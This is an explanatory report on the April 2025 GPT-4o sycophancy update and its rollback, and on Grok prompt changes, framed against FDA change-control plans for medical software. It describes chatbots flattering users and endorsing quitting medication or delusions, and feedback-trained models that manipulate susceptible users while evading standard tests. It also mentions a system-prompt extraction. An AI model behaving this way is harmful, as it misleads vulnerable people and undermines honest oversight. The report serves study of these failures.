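# The 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and Grok prompt incidents as failures of update control

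## How chatbots are updated and what a pre-authorized change plan is

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that caused it to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. In February, May and July that year, changes to the instructions behind Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, made it hide sources, push a racial conspiracy theory and praise Hitler.

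In each of these incidents, the developer was changing a product that people already used. Chatbot developers do this constantly, mostly without anyone outside the company noticing. US medical-device law has a procedure for software that keeps changing in this way. The manufacturer and the regulator agree beforehand which future changes may go out, which tests must come first, and which limits apply. Those changes form a change envelope, the set of future updates a developer may ship without fresh approval.

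### The three update channels

A chatbot is a language model plus ordinary software. Each time a user sends a message, the software places the developer's instructions, called the system prompt, before it. The software may also add search results or facts saved from earlier conversations. The model then replies to all of this text. A developer can therefore change the chatbot's behavior by giving the model new training, editing the system prompt, or changing the surrounding software.

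New training is the slowest way to update a chatbot. A developer first builds a base model from a large body of text, then post-trains it to shape how it behaves with users. OpenAI described its post-training procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a detailed account of the GPT-4o episode. The model first learns from a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

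The scores come from reward signals. OpenAI combines many of them, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The balance between the signals matters as much as which signals are chosen, because training pushes up the combined score. Adding a signal, or giving an existing one more weight, reduces the relative influence of the others. The developer does not specify the resulting behavior directly, so it has to test the model to find out how it behaves.

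Some of those tests are launch gates: checks that an update must pass before release and that can stop the release. A test whose results people merely take into account is not a gate, however thorough it may be. OpenAI listed four kinds of check in its process as of spring 2025:

- Offline evaluations ran the candidate model through fixed sets of test material on mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality.
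- Internal experts spent time talking to it, an exercise the company informally called "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but those with blocking power looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users. Tests for deception and for hallucination (invented facts) served more to track progress.
- An A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their usage patterns.

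OpenAI reserved red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses, for frontier models and risky new product features. An update meant only to adjust personality could be released without it.

By early May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Each combined many small training changes that the company had tested separately. A developer cannot simply remove one of these changes from a finished model, so it returns the live system to an earlier version, called a rollback, and loses the good changes along with the bad. The GPT-4o rollback took around 24 hours.

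A system prompt is plain text that the model receives before each reply. Editing it doesn't change the model itself, so the edit takes effect as soon as the servers use the new wording. The prompt can set a tone, rule out a topic or name sources to prefer or ignore. It is a weak way to give the model new abilities, and it does not reliably override strong habits from training. Late on the Sunday after the April release, OpenAI edited the prompt to reduce the harm quickly, but it still began replacing the model the next day. Restoring the old text undoes an edit. The effects of an edit are harder to predict than its simplicity suggests, because a sentence written for one kind of question is also sent with every other question.

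The code around the model controls which system prompt it receives, what the search tool fetches, which version of the model answers and which replies a filter blocks. A programmer can change the model's instructions by pointing the software to a different prompt file, without editing any prompt text. Reverting the code is quick once someone has found the change responsible, but finding it may take longer because the model and the stored prompts can look unchanged.

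Practice varies between companies, and they publish much less about the two faster channels than about training. As a rough guide:

| Update channel | What it can change | Time to ship | How to reverse it | Who usually approves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Abilities, tone and habits across all subjects | Weeks or months | Restore an earlier model | Those who run the model-launch review |
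| System prompt | Standing instructions on tone, topics and sources | Minutes or hours | Restore the earlier text | The product team, sometimes a single engineer |
| Surrounding code | Which prompt, data, model and filters apply | Hours or days | Revert the code, once someone has found the fault | Another programmer, in ordinary code review |

How closely a chatbot change is reviewed tends to depend on how much work it takes to make, and little on how many conversations it will affect. OpenAI described a staged review for new models but no procedure for approving prompt edits, although an edit can reach the same users in a fraction of the time. Developers have good reason to keep prompt edits fast, because they use them to limit the damage when a trained model misbehaves. But a careless edit reaches users just as quickly as a repair, and code review, which mainly checks that software works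 as its programmer intended, may not include checking what the chatbot will then tell people.

### The predetermined change control plan

Makers of medical software had the opposite problem of too much approval. A US manufacturer must generally apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a change affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Machine-learning software improves by retraining on new data, so this rule could require a new application for every significant round of retraining. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed a solution called the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The manufacturer describes its future changes in the original application, and the FDA reviews them together with the device.

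Congress wrote pre-authorized change plans into law on December 29, 2022, by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*). Under that section, a change to a medical device needs no new application if it is consistent with a plan that FDA has already approved or cleared. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot use a plan to sell a deficient device and promise to fix it later.

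FDA explained what a plan for AI software should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), published that December. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is dated August 18, 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The two versions appear to differ little in substance. FDA's summary of the newer one lists the same three parts, and Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, locate its decision flowchart and six worked scenarios on the same pages as in the 2024 text.

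The plan opens with a description of modifications. FDA wants a limited number of changes, each specific enough for the manufacturer to test. "We will improve the model" would be too vague, but "We will retrain on new data from the same kind of scanner to raise the detection rate from one stated figure to another" might be acceptable. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update, whether software or people will make the changes, and whether all devices will get the same version or some hospitals will get their own. Suitable changes include better measured performance, compatibility with new equipment, and retraining for a group of patients for whom data used to be scarce. The manufacturer leaves changes too small to need an application out of the plan and only documents them.

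The modification protocol comes next and is the core of the document. It describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and deliver the update for each planned change. The manufacturer sets acceptance criteria, the results a change must achieve, before it has anything to test, because a team that sees the results first can find reasons to accept a disappointing number or dismiss a worrying one. For the same reason, the developers may not use the test data while building the update.

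FDA also asks manufacturers to compare each new version with both the last modified version and the original device. If a manufacturer compared each version only with its predecessor, small losses that are tolerable alone could add up unnoticed. Besides testing the feature it set out to change, the manufacturer should confirm that the device still meets any other specification the change might affect. The chatbot counterpart of such a side effect is leakage, the share of decisions that an update changes outside the region where its developer declared it would act. For delivery, the manufacturer says how it will tell users what has changed and how it will monitor the device in use. FDA also suggests that it consider whether there are criteria or a plan for rolling an update back.

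In the last part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each planned change, then considers how the changes affect one another and estimates their cumulative effect. The assessment must also cover the rest of the device, including other software and hardware. Under such a plan, OpenAI, which tested its training changes separately and shipped them together, would have had to state in advance what it expected from the combination.

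### When a change fails its tests or is not in the plan

If an update misses its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and does not ship the update. FDA allows a retest only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Even if other results are encouraging, the company may not release the failed update without going back to the regulator.

A manufacturer will likely need a new application for a significant change that the plan does not describe, or for a described change made by methods other than those in the plan. Altering the plan itself generally requires an application too, which stops a company from expanding the range of pre-authorized changes on its own. FDA's guidance contains recommendations, and a manufacturer may propose another approach, but a plan that FDA has authorized is legally binding. Departing from it would generally make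 the device "adulterated and misbranded", which would bar it from interstate commerce, and FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

One of FDA's hypothetical examples shows the limits of what a plan permits. Software in an intensive care unit reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The plan permits retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the software detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's. If a retrained model meets both requirements, the manufacturer updates the labeling, informs users and releases it. Suppose instead that retraining leaves both figures unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the model can also predict instability before it begins. Adding that claim to the device's indications for use requires a new application,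 even though the old functions still work and the new one looks like an improvement, because the plan included neither the claim nor a method for testing it.

A second example concerns software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains it for a group of patients as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard (the measure of a correct answer) from the one in its protocol. This manufacturer too must apply again, because it chose the new standard after authorization, not because FDA assumes the standard is worse.

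### Applying the plan to chatbots

No such plan bound any chatbot developer in 2025. Section 515C concerns medical devices, and software counts as one only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. OpenAI and xAI offered ChatGPT and Grok as general-purpose chatbots, so they had no duty to write a change plan, and FDA had no application to review.

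Comparing their updates with a PCCP is therefore a thought experiment. It can show where control was missing, but not that either company broke a rule. The comparison involves two yes-or-no questions about each update: had anyone described that kind of change beforehand, and did the change have to pass a test with a fixed threshold before release? Both answers may be no even if the company tested extensively.

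The comparison is imperfect because a medical device has a fixed intended use, while people use chatbots for almost anything, which makes it much harder to tell when an update goes beyond its scope. The two categories do overlap, since UpDoc, a medical device built on a language model, has an authorized change plan. But even in medicine, regulators have not settled how to oversee generative AI. In a discussion paper issued in August 2026, FDA (2026) asked how it should assess devices that use generative AI, both before and after they reach the market.

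The device rules' definition of a significant change applies fairly well to chatbots. A change is significant if it could affect safety or effectiveness, regardless of how much work it took or which part of the product it altered. By that definition, a one-line edit to a system prompt can be more significant than months of retraining. A change plan that covered only new training would therefore leave out the two fastest ways to change a chatbot.

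## GPT-4o, April 2025: how a new reward signal made the model flatter users

OpenAI made the April 2025 update to GPT-4o through new post-training, the slowest update channel. It finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25, and that weekend people began posting screenshots of the chatbot approving of almost anything they told it.

One user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully," according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a summary of the episode by four former US government technologists. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) quotes a similar reply to a user who planned to quit medication: "I am so proud of you, and I honor your journey." ChatGPT also praised a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" and, after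 an hour's conversation, insisted that another user was a divine messenger.

OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In the medication case, the model endorsed the user's decision. Its warm tone would have done little harm if the reply had also told the user to call a doctor.

We can't tell from screenshots how often any of this happened, because people post the most striking replies. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, even a rare fault would produce plenty of them. OpenAI's own admission is better evidence that the model had changed. SiliconANGLE reported that Reddit users had complained of a "praise bias" since the start of the year, so we need to explain why existing sycophancy increased.

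### The cause as OpenAI gave it

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short notice that accompanied the rollback, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and so produced responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The software developer Simon Willison called that post "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer one that followed on May 2.

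In the longer account, OpenAI said the update had combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory, and fresher data. The feedback change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not say what the primary signal measured.

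Thumbs data is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because the user wanted a particular answer and gives the rating moments after reading it. Someone who has just quit their medication may give a thumbs-up to an encouraging answer, and that rating stays the same even if they regret quitting a month later.

OpenAI was less definite about the other two changes. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect, and it did not explain how fresher data might have contributed. It said each change had looked beneficial individually but "may have played a part" when combined.

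### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how changes that look fine separately can do harm together. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI.

Suppose a user asks what the model thinks of their business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on user feedback. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback carries a share *w* of the total weight and the primary reward carries the rest, the combined scores are:

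- candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
- flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The candid answer scores higher until *w* reaches one third, where the two are equal. Above that, the flattering answer scores higher. Suppose feedback starts with no weight and the developer prepares three changes that each shift 0.15 of the weight to it.

| Changes included | Weight on feedback | Candid score | Flattering score | Flattering replies after training |
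|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Any one | 0.15 | 0.755 | 0.645 | 8% |
| Any two | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 17% |
| All three | 0.45 | 0.665 | 0.735 | 33% |

If a developer tests the changes one at a time, or even two together, the candid answer still wins. But each change cuts its lead, which began at 0.20, by 0.09, so recording the size of the lead and not just the winner would have warned the developer.

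Calculating the last column takes a further step, because training only makes the higher-scoring answer more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyzed the standard mathematical idealization, in which training maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favors reward over staying close to the starting model, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. With only two possible answers, the odds of the flattering one are multiplied by *e* raised to β times its lead in reward over the candid one.

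The table assumes that the starting model flatters 20% of the time and that β is 10. With none of the changes, training cuts flattery to 3%, which illustrates how a primary reward could hold sycophancy in check. Each change then roughly doubles the rate. A single change already raises flattery from 3% to 8%, so "harmless alone" slightly understates its effect in this example. Training stops suppressing flattery and starts increasing it at a weight of one third.

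The example treats all three changes as shifts in weight. Memory and fresher data may have worked quite differently, so for them the 0.15 represents any push in the same direction.

### Do people's ratings favor agreement?

The idea that human ratings reward agreement was well established by 2025. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of responses that people had already compared for helpfulness. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

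The same researchers tested a preference model that had helped to train Anthropic's Claude 2. A preference model learns to predict human choices, so its score can serve as a reward signal. The researchers gave it 266 common misconceptions with answers that either endorsed or corrected them. As a stress test, they picked each sycophantic answer as the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. The model scored the sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

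It is less clear whether training on such scores makes a model more sycophantic. Some forms of sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was sycophantic before that stage began. When Sharma and colleagues instead drew up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the one that the preference model scored highest, two of the three forms of sycophancy they measured decreased. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) offers a more direct counterexample. It compared an open model, OpenChat-3.5, with Starling-LM, a version further trained against a reward model, on feedback about 100 poems. Starling-LM was plainly sycophantic, giving more positive feedback 70% of the time when the user liked the poem and 7% of the time when the user disliked it, but the extra training had added very little to this sycophancy.

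Both results are consistent with the mathematical analysis by Shapira and colleagues. In their analysis, training increases agreement with a false belief only where agreeing answers get more reward than correcting ones, which can vary from prompt to prompt. To see how often agreement gets more reward, they collected questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they chose from more replies, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others.

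So a reward signal can make a model more truthful on most questions but more sycophantic on a large minority, and an average over all questions could hide the increase in sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favor agreement because it seems supportive, or because they hold the mistaken belief themselves. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. They did not test this conjecture. ChatGPT users who give a thumbs up or down are rating replies to their own prompts, whereas the crowdworkers who judged the misconceptions in 2023 were rating answers to somebody else. If the conjecture is right, the earlier experiments understate how strongly a thumbs reward can favor agreement.

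### What happens when developers train on users' reactions

The first detailed warning came about five months before the GPT-4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire and rewarded it for encouraging them. The chatbot had started with ordinary safety training, but within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use, theft and violence. It kept doing so even when the researchers mixed large amounts of safety data into the training.

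The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users reward bad advice. The model learned to recognize those users from hints about their character and gave everyone else sensible answers. The sycophancy tests that Sharma and colleagues had released in 2023 often showed no change, and with only 2% of users susceptible, they showed no difference from the original model. A model can therefore learn dangerous behavior from a small group's ratings while its average scores stay the same. The experiment doesn't show how real people rate chatbots, because the researchers wrote the simulated users to reward harmful replies.

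*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a real-world test, which Meta ran using the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from its Meta AI chatbot. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one, then post-trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to this "Love" reward. That weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, while helpfulness stayed at 0.7 and safety at 0.3.

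The team then ran a live A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version. Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower Love weight and by 28% at the higher one. The smaller gain is uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from under 1% to almost 19%. Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% and 16%, and safety scores also fell. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

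The Love-trained versions also learned to earn hearts by saying goodbye, because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% and 2.8% in the two trained versions. At the highest Love weight, the model sometimes said it turn after turn to a user who had not finished the conversation. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

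This is good evidence for half of OpenAI's explanation. Adding a modest reward based on user reactions changed a deployed chatbot's personality and lowered its scores on the other rewards, and users gave it more hearts. The evidence for the other half is weaker because Han and colleagues did not measure whether the model agreed with false beliefs or approved of bad decisions, though they noticed that their Love model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. They mostly documented a change of tone, which may not be what matters. Cinoo Lee, a co-author of a later study of sycophantic chatbots, told reporters that varying the tone while keeping the content the same had not affected the team's results (Fortune, 2026).

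The best real-world data on the content of rated conversations comes from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. An automated classifier picked out those with "disempowerment potential", meaning they could leave the user with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that were not really their own. Sycophantic validation was the most common way such conversations risked distorting a user's view of reality.

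These conversations received thumbs-up ratings more often than average, as did the rarer ones in which the user had visibly come to believe something false. Ratings fell below average only where users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgments, and those users often expressed regret. Users seem to give lower ratings for this kind of harm when they notice it before the conversation ends, and otherwise may give a thumbs-up.

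That is a correlation, and the ratings covered whole conversations. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more candid Claude. The researchers also checked whether a preference model would pass on the users' bias. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and had a standard Anthropic preference model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, choose among them. Its choices did not much change how common disempowering replies were. The broader reward appears to have canceled out the users' preference without reversing it, which would leave little margin if a developer then added raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

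### Outside measurements of GPT-4o

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have run the same test under the same conditions on the old model, the April 25 model and the restored one. There was little time to do so, because the update was fully live for only a few days and ChatGPT no longer used it once the rollback was complete.

The evidence from those weeks is informal. Fortune described a screenshot in which GPT-4o enthusiastically encouraged someone who felt like both "god" and a "prophet". After the rollback, a reporter from CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether she was a god, and it told her there was no evidence that any human was a literal deity. The contrast is encouraging, but the second example is a single reply, and it answered a reporter's direct question rather than a user's stated belief.

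Steven Adler, who once led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) before the rollback that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". On May 8, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler (sjadler, 2025) argued that OpenAI should have had tests for sycophancy, and asked what they would have shown if OpenAI had run them. One reason to take this question seriously is that standard sycophancy tests missed much of the harm in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

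In a later, more careful audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the restored GPT-4o line with its successor, GPT-5. They wrote 14 opening messages involving conspiracy theories, mania or psychosis, and pseudoscience, and had another language model play the user for 20 turns. They ran each scenario twice on each model, once in the ordinary ChatGPT interface and once through the API, which programmers use, for a total of 56 conversations. Two research assistants graded every reply for sycophancy, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice, and for good behavior such as pushing back.

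In the chat interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behavior per turn as GPT-5, though GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. The sample is small, with one conversation for each combination. The two graders agreed only moderately, but the gap appeared with either one. OpenAI had already rolled this GPT-4o back to "more balanced" behavior, so withdrawing the April update evidently did not fix the model.

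Two other results make before-and-after comparisons harder. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the chat interface, even though OpenAI offers that API version for evaluating the ChatGPT model. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API endpoint two months apart, its behavior reversed completely. An outsider who measured GPT-4o in March and again in May 2025 could not have been sure that the April update caused the difference.

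Sycophancy was not limited to one update. Futurism's *Calling a Spade a Shovel* reported on researchers who gave chatbots 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In 42% of cases, the chatbots sided with someone whose conduct the forum had judged inappropriate. According to the same article, when OpenAI announced in the summer of 2025 that GPT-5 would replace GPT-4o, users were so angry that the company brought the older model back a day later. Many of them liked GPT-4o as it was, which is a problem for any reward based on user preferences.

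### Which change did it?

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It never published an ablation, in which a developer retrains a model without one component to see what that component contributed. The rollback removed all the changes at once, so it can confirm only that something in the update was responsible.

Remarks by OpenAI staff suggest more than one cause. Georgetown Law quotes Joanne Jang, then head of model behavior, saying that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback, which fits the official account. But it also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer there, saying that the update "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". A faulty system prompt is a different cause in a different update channel, and OpenAI's May 2 account mentions the prompt only as part of the repair. The feedback signal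 may also have been less new than it seemed, since the company's first notice described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of how it teaches its models. The April update may have changed only how much that data counted.

An ablation would settle much of this. The three changes can be combined in eight ways, from none to all three, so it would take eight training runs. Testing each resulting model with the old and new system prompts would give sixteen cases. That is not an unreasonable amount of work. Han and colleagues trained each version of their 70-billion-parameter model in one or two days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips, though OpenAI has not said what a GPT-4o run requires. OpenAI had already tested many of its changes separately, but its release tests did not include a sycophancy evaluation, so the finding that they "looked beneficial individually" is weak evidence of how much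 each one contributed to the flattery.

How to prevent a repeat depends on whether the three changes caused the fault together or the thumbs reward caused it alone. In the worked example, leaving out any one of the changes brings the weight on feedback back to 0.30, and the candid answer scores higher again. If the thumbs reward had instead shifted the weight by 0.40 by itself, leaving out the memory change or the fresher data would not have fixed the fault, but a sycophancy test of the thumbs reward alone would have caught it before anyone combined the changes. OpenAI's published account is compatible with both possibilities.

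## GPT-4o, April 2025: the release decision, the rollback and OpenAI's promises

OpenAI had four kinds of check that might have caught the April model's flattery before release, whichever change caused it. Some of its testers were uneasy about the model, but OpenAI released it anyway.

### What each check found

OpenAI wrote that its offline evaluations, including those for behavior, "generally looked good". None of them measured sycophancy, and OpenAI had no other release test for it, although its Model Spec already discouraged it. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as models mirroring users and users relying on models emotionally, but that work was not part of the release process.

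OpenAI described no minimum score on these evaluations. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that staff did use scores to choose between versions of the April update. Engineers made many versions, each with a slightly different training recipe, and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. A version could be dropped at this stage for poor coding but not for sycophancy, because nobody was scoring sycophancy.

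In the expert spot checks, model designers gave an advisory opinion on whether the model's replies felt helpful, respectful and in keeping with the Model Spec. This check was the most likely to catch a fault that nobody had thought to measure, and to some extent it did. Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though OpenAI wrote that some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

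Only the safety evaluations could block the launch. Besides testing for malicious use, OpenAI checked answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. It did not publish this update's results, but the model presumably passed, since a failure should have stopped the release. Tests for malicious use would not have covered someone telling the chatbot that they had quit their medication. The health questions were more relevant, but asking about a drug is different from seeking approval for a decision already made.

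The A/B test was last on OpenAI's list, and the users who tried the new version liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the winning candidate was called HH internally. Four employees told them that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI described no A/B result that would automatically block or approve a launch, but the A/B result decided this one.

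The A/B test was a poor check on this update because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then judged it partly by the same kind of rating. If the training worked, ratings would rise whether the answers had become better or just more pleasing. FDA's rule that developers keep test data out of development would not have solved this, because even new users would have tended to reward agreement.

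Small tests are also poor at detecting rare harms. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a hypothetical A/B test with 100,000 people in each group, about 70 people per group would show such signs. An update that raised that number by a tenth would add seven cases, and chance alone often produces a larger difference. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) likewise attributes the wide error bars on its measurements to rare events and small tests.

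### The decision to launch

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the people who had tried the model responded well, and a week later it called that decision "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was overruling its own experts on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests.

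Employees told the Times about a more specific warning than the one in OpenAI's account. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH felt off, and that it tried too hard to prolong conversations and was extravagant in its approval of users. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy.

That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. OpenAI also said it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so perhaps staff discussed the problem but never recorded it as a formal finding. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, takes the statement to mean that nobody had told the testers to look for sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI described no step that required someone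 to answer a tester's objection before the launch.

The order of the checks also differs between the two accounts. OpenAI listed the spot checks before the A/B test, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries place Model Behavior's check after HH had won with users. If the reporters are right about the order, the testers were arguing against a version that the company already had a commercial reason to want.

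That reason is the most important thing the Times added to OpenAI's account, which had mentioned only "usage patterns". By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for Nick Turley's product team. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the reporters that the company watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Sometimes they do, but people also come back because they enjoy being praised, and the return rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Much of this account comes from unnamed employees. OpenAI has not published the A/B figures, so we don't know how large HH's advantage was.

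### From rollout to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI began rolling out the update. |
| Friday, April 25 | It completed the rollout and published a short release note. |
| Saturday and Sunday, April 26–27 | It monitored early use while complaints spread. |
| Late Sunday, April 27 | It edited the system prompt. |
| Monday, April 28 | It began restoring an earlier model, which took about 24 hours. |
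| Tuesday, April 29 | It finished the rollback and published its first explanation. |
| Friday, May 2 | It published the longer explanation. |

The entry for the update in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* listed better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to how the model responded, but did not mention the new reward signal. Chief executive Sam Altman announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that he also conceded that the model still "glazes too much", slang for laying on flattery. The original version of that article appeared on April 26, so Altman had publicly acknowledged the problem at least a day before the company acted on it.

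OpenAI had made the update through post-training, but its first remedy was a lighter kind of change, a few sentences in the system prompt. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported wording that a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt included "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking," and the new one included "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." If the extracts are accurate, the old instruction could have added to the effect of the training, which would fit the OpenAI designer's remark that a system message had caused unintended behavior.

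The edit was quick but left the trained habit in place. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, pointed this out at the time, and OpenAI acknowledged the same weakness in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that developers who tell a model to stop being sycophantic might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

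OpenAI described no test of the new prompt wording before it went out to users. That is understandable in an emergency, but the fix probably received less scrutiny than the update it was meant to correct. The edit may also have outlasted the emergency. Willison called it a temporary fix, but OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had adjusted the prompt "for the model that remained in production".

### Which version came back

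OpenAI said only that it had returned to the previous GPT-4o. DeepLearning.AI's article identified this as the November 2024 version, gpt-4o-2024-11-20. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was a version from late March 2025 that staff called GG.

OpenAI most likely restored the March version. Its release notes say that it reverted "the most recent update", and the entry before that update is dated March 27. The confusion with the November 2024 version probably comes from the way OpenAI names models for programmers. It offers some versions under a fixed date, so that they stay the same, and others under a label that always points to the latest model. The March version had only the moving label, and the November 2024 version remains the last dated version of GPT-4o, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Anyone looking for the last dated version before April would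 therefore have found the November one.

OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to the March version, which was itself sycophantic. Altman wrote on April 27 that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too flattering and annoying, as quoted in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, and a couple of updates would include March's. Employees told the Times that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would lose the March gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI could not separate those gains from the flattery, so it accepted some of the flattery. That helps explain why the later audit by Kirgis and colleagues still found so much bad behavior in GPT-4o.

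### OpenAI's two explanations

In its April 29 post, OpenAI presented the episode as a training error and, in part, a matter of taste, because, with so many users, "a single default can't capture every preference". It promised better training, more evaluations, more ways for users to test models before deployment, and more control over the chatbot's personality, including a choice of several defaults. It did not mention the review process, the A/B test or the testers who had found the model odd.

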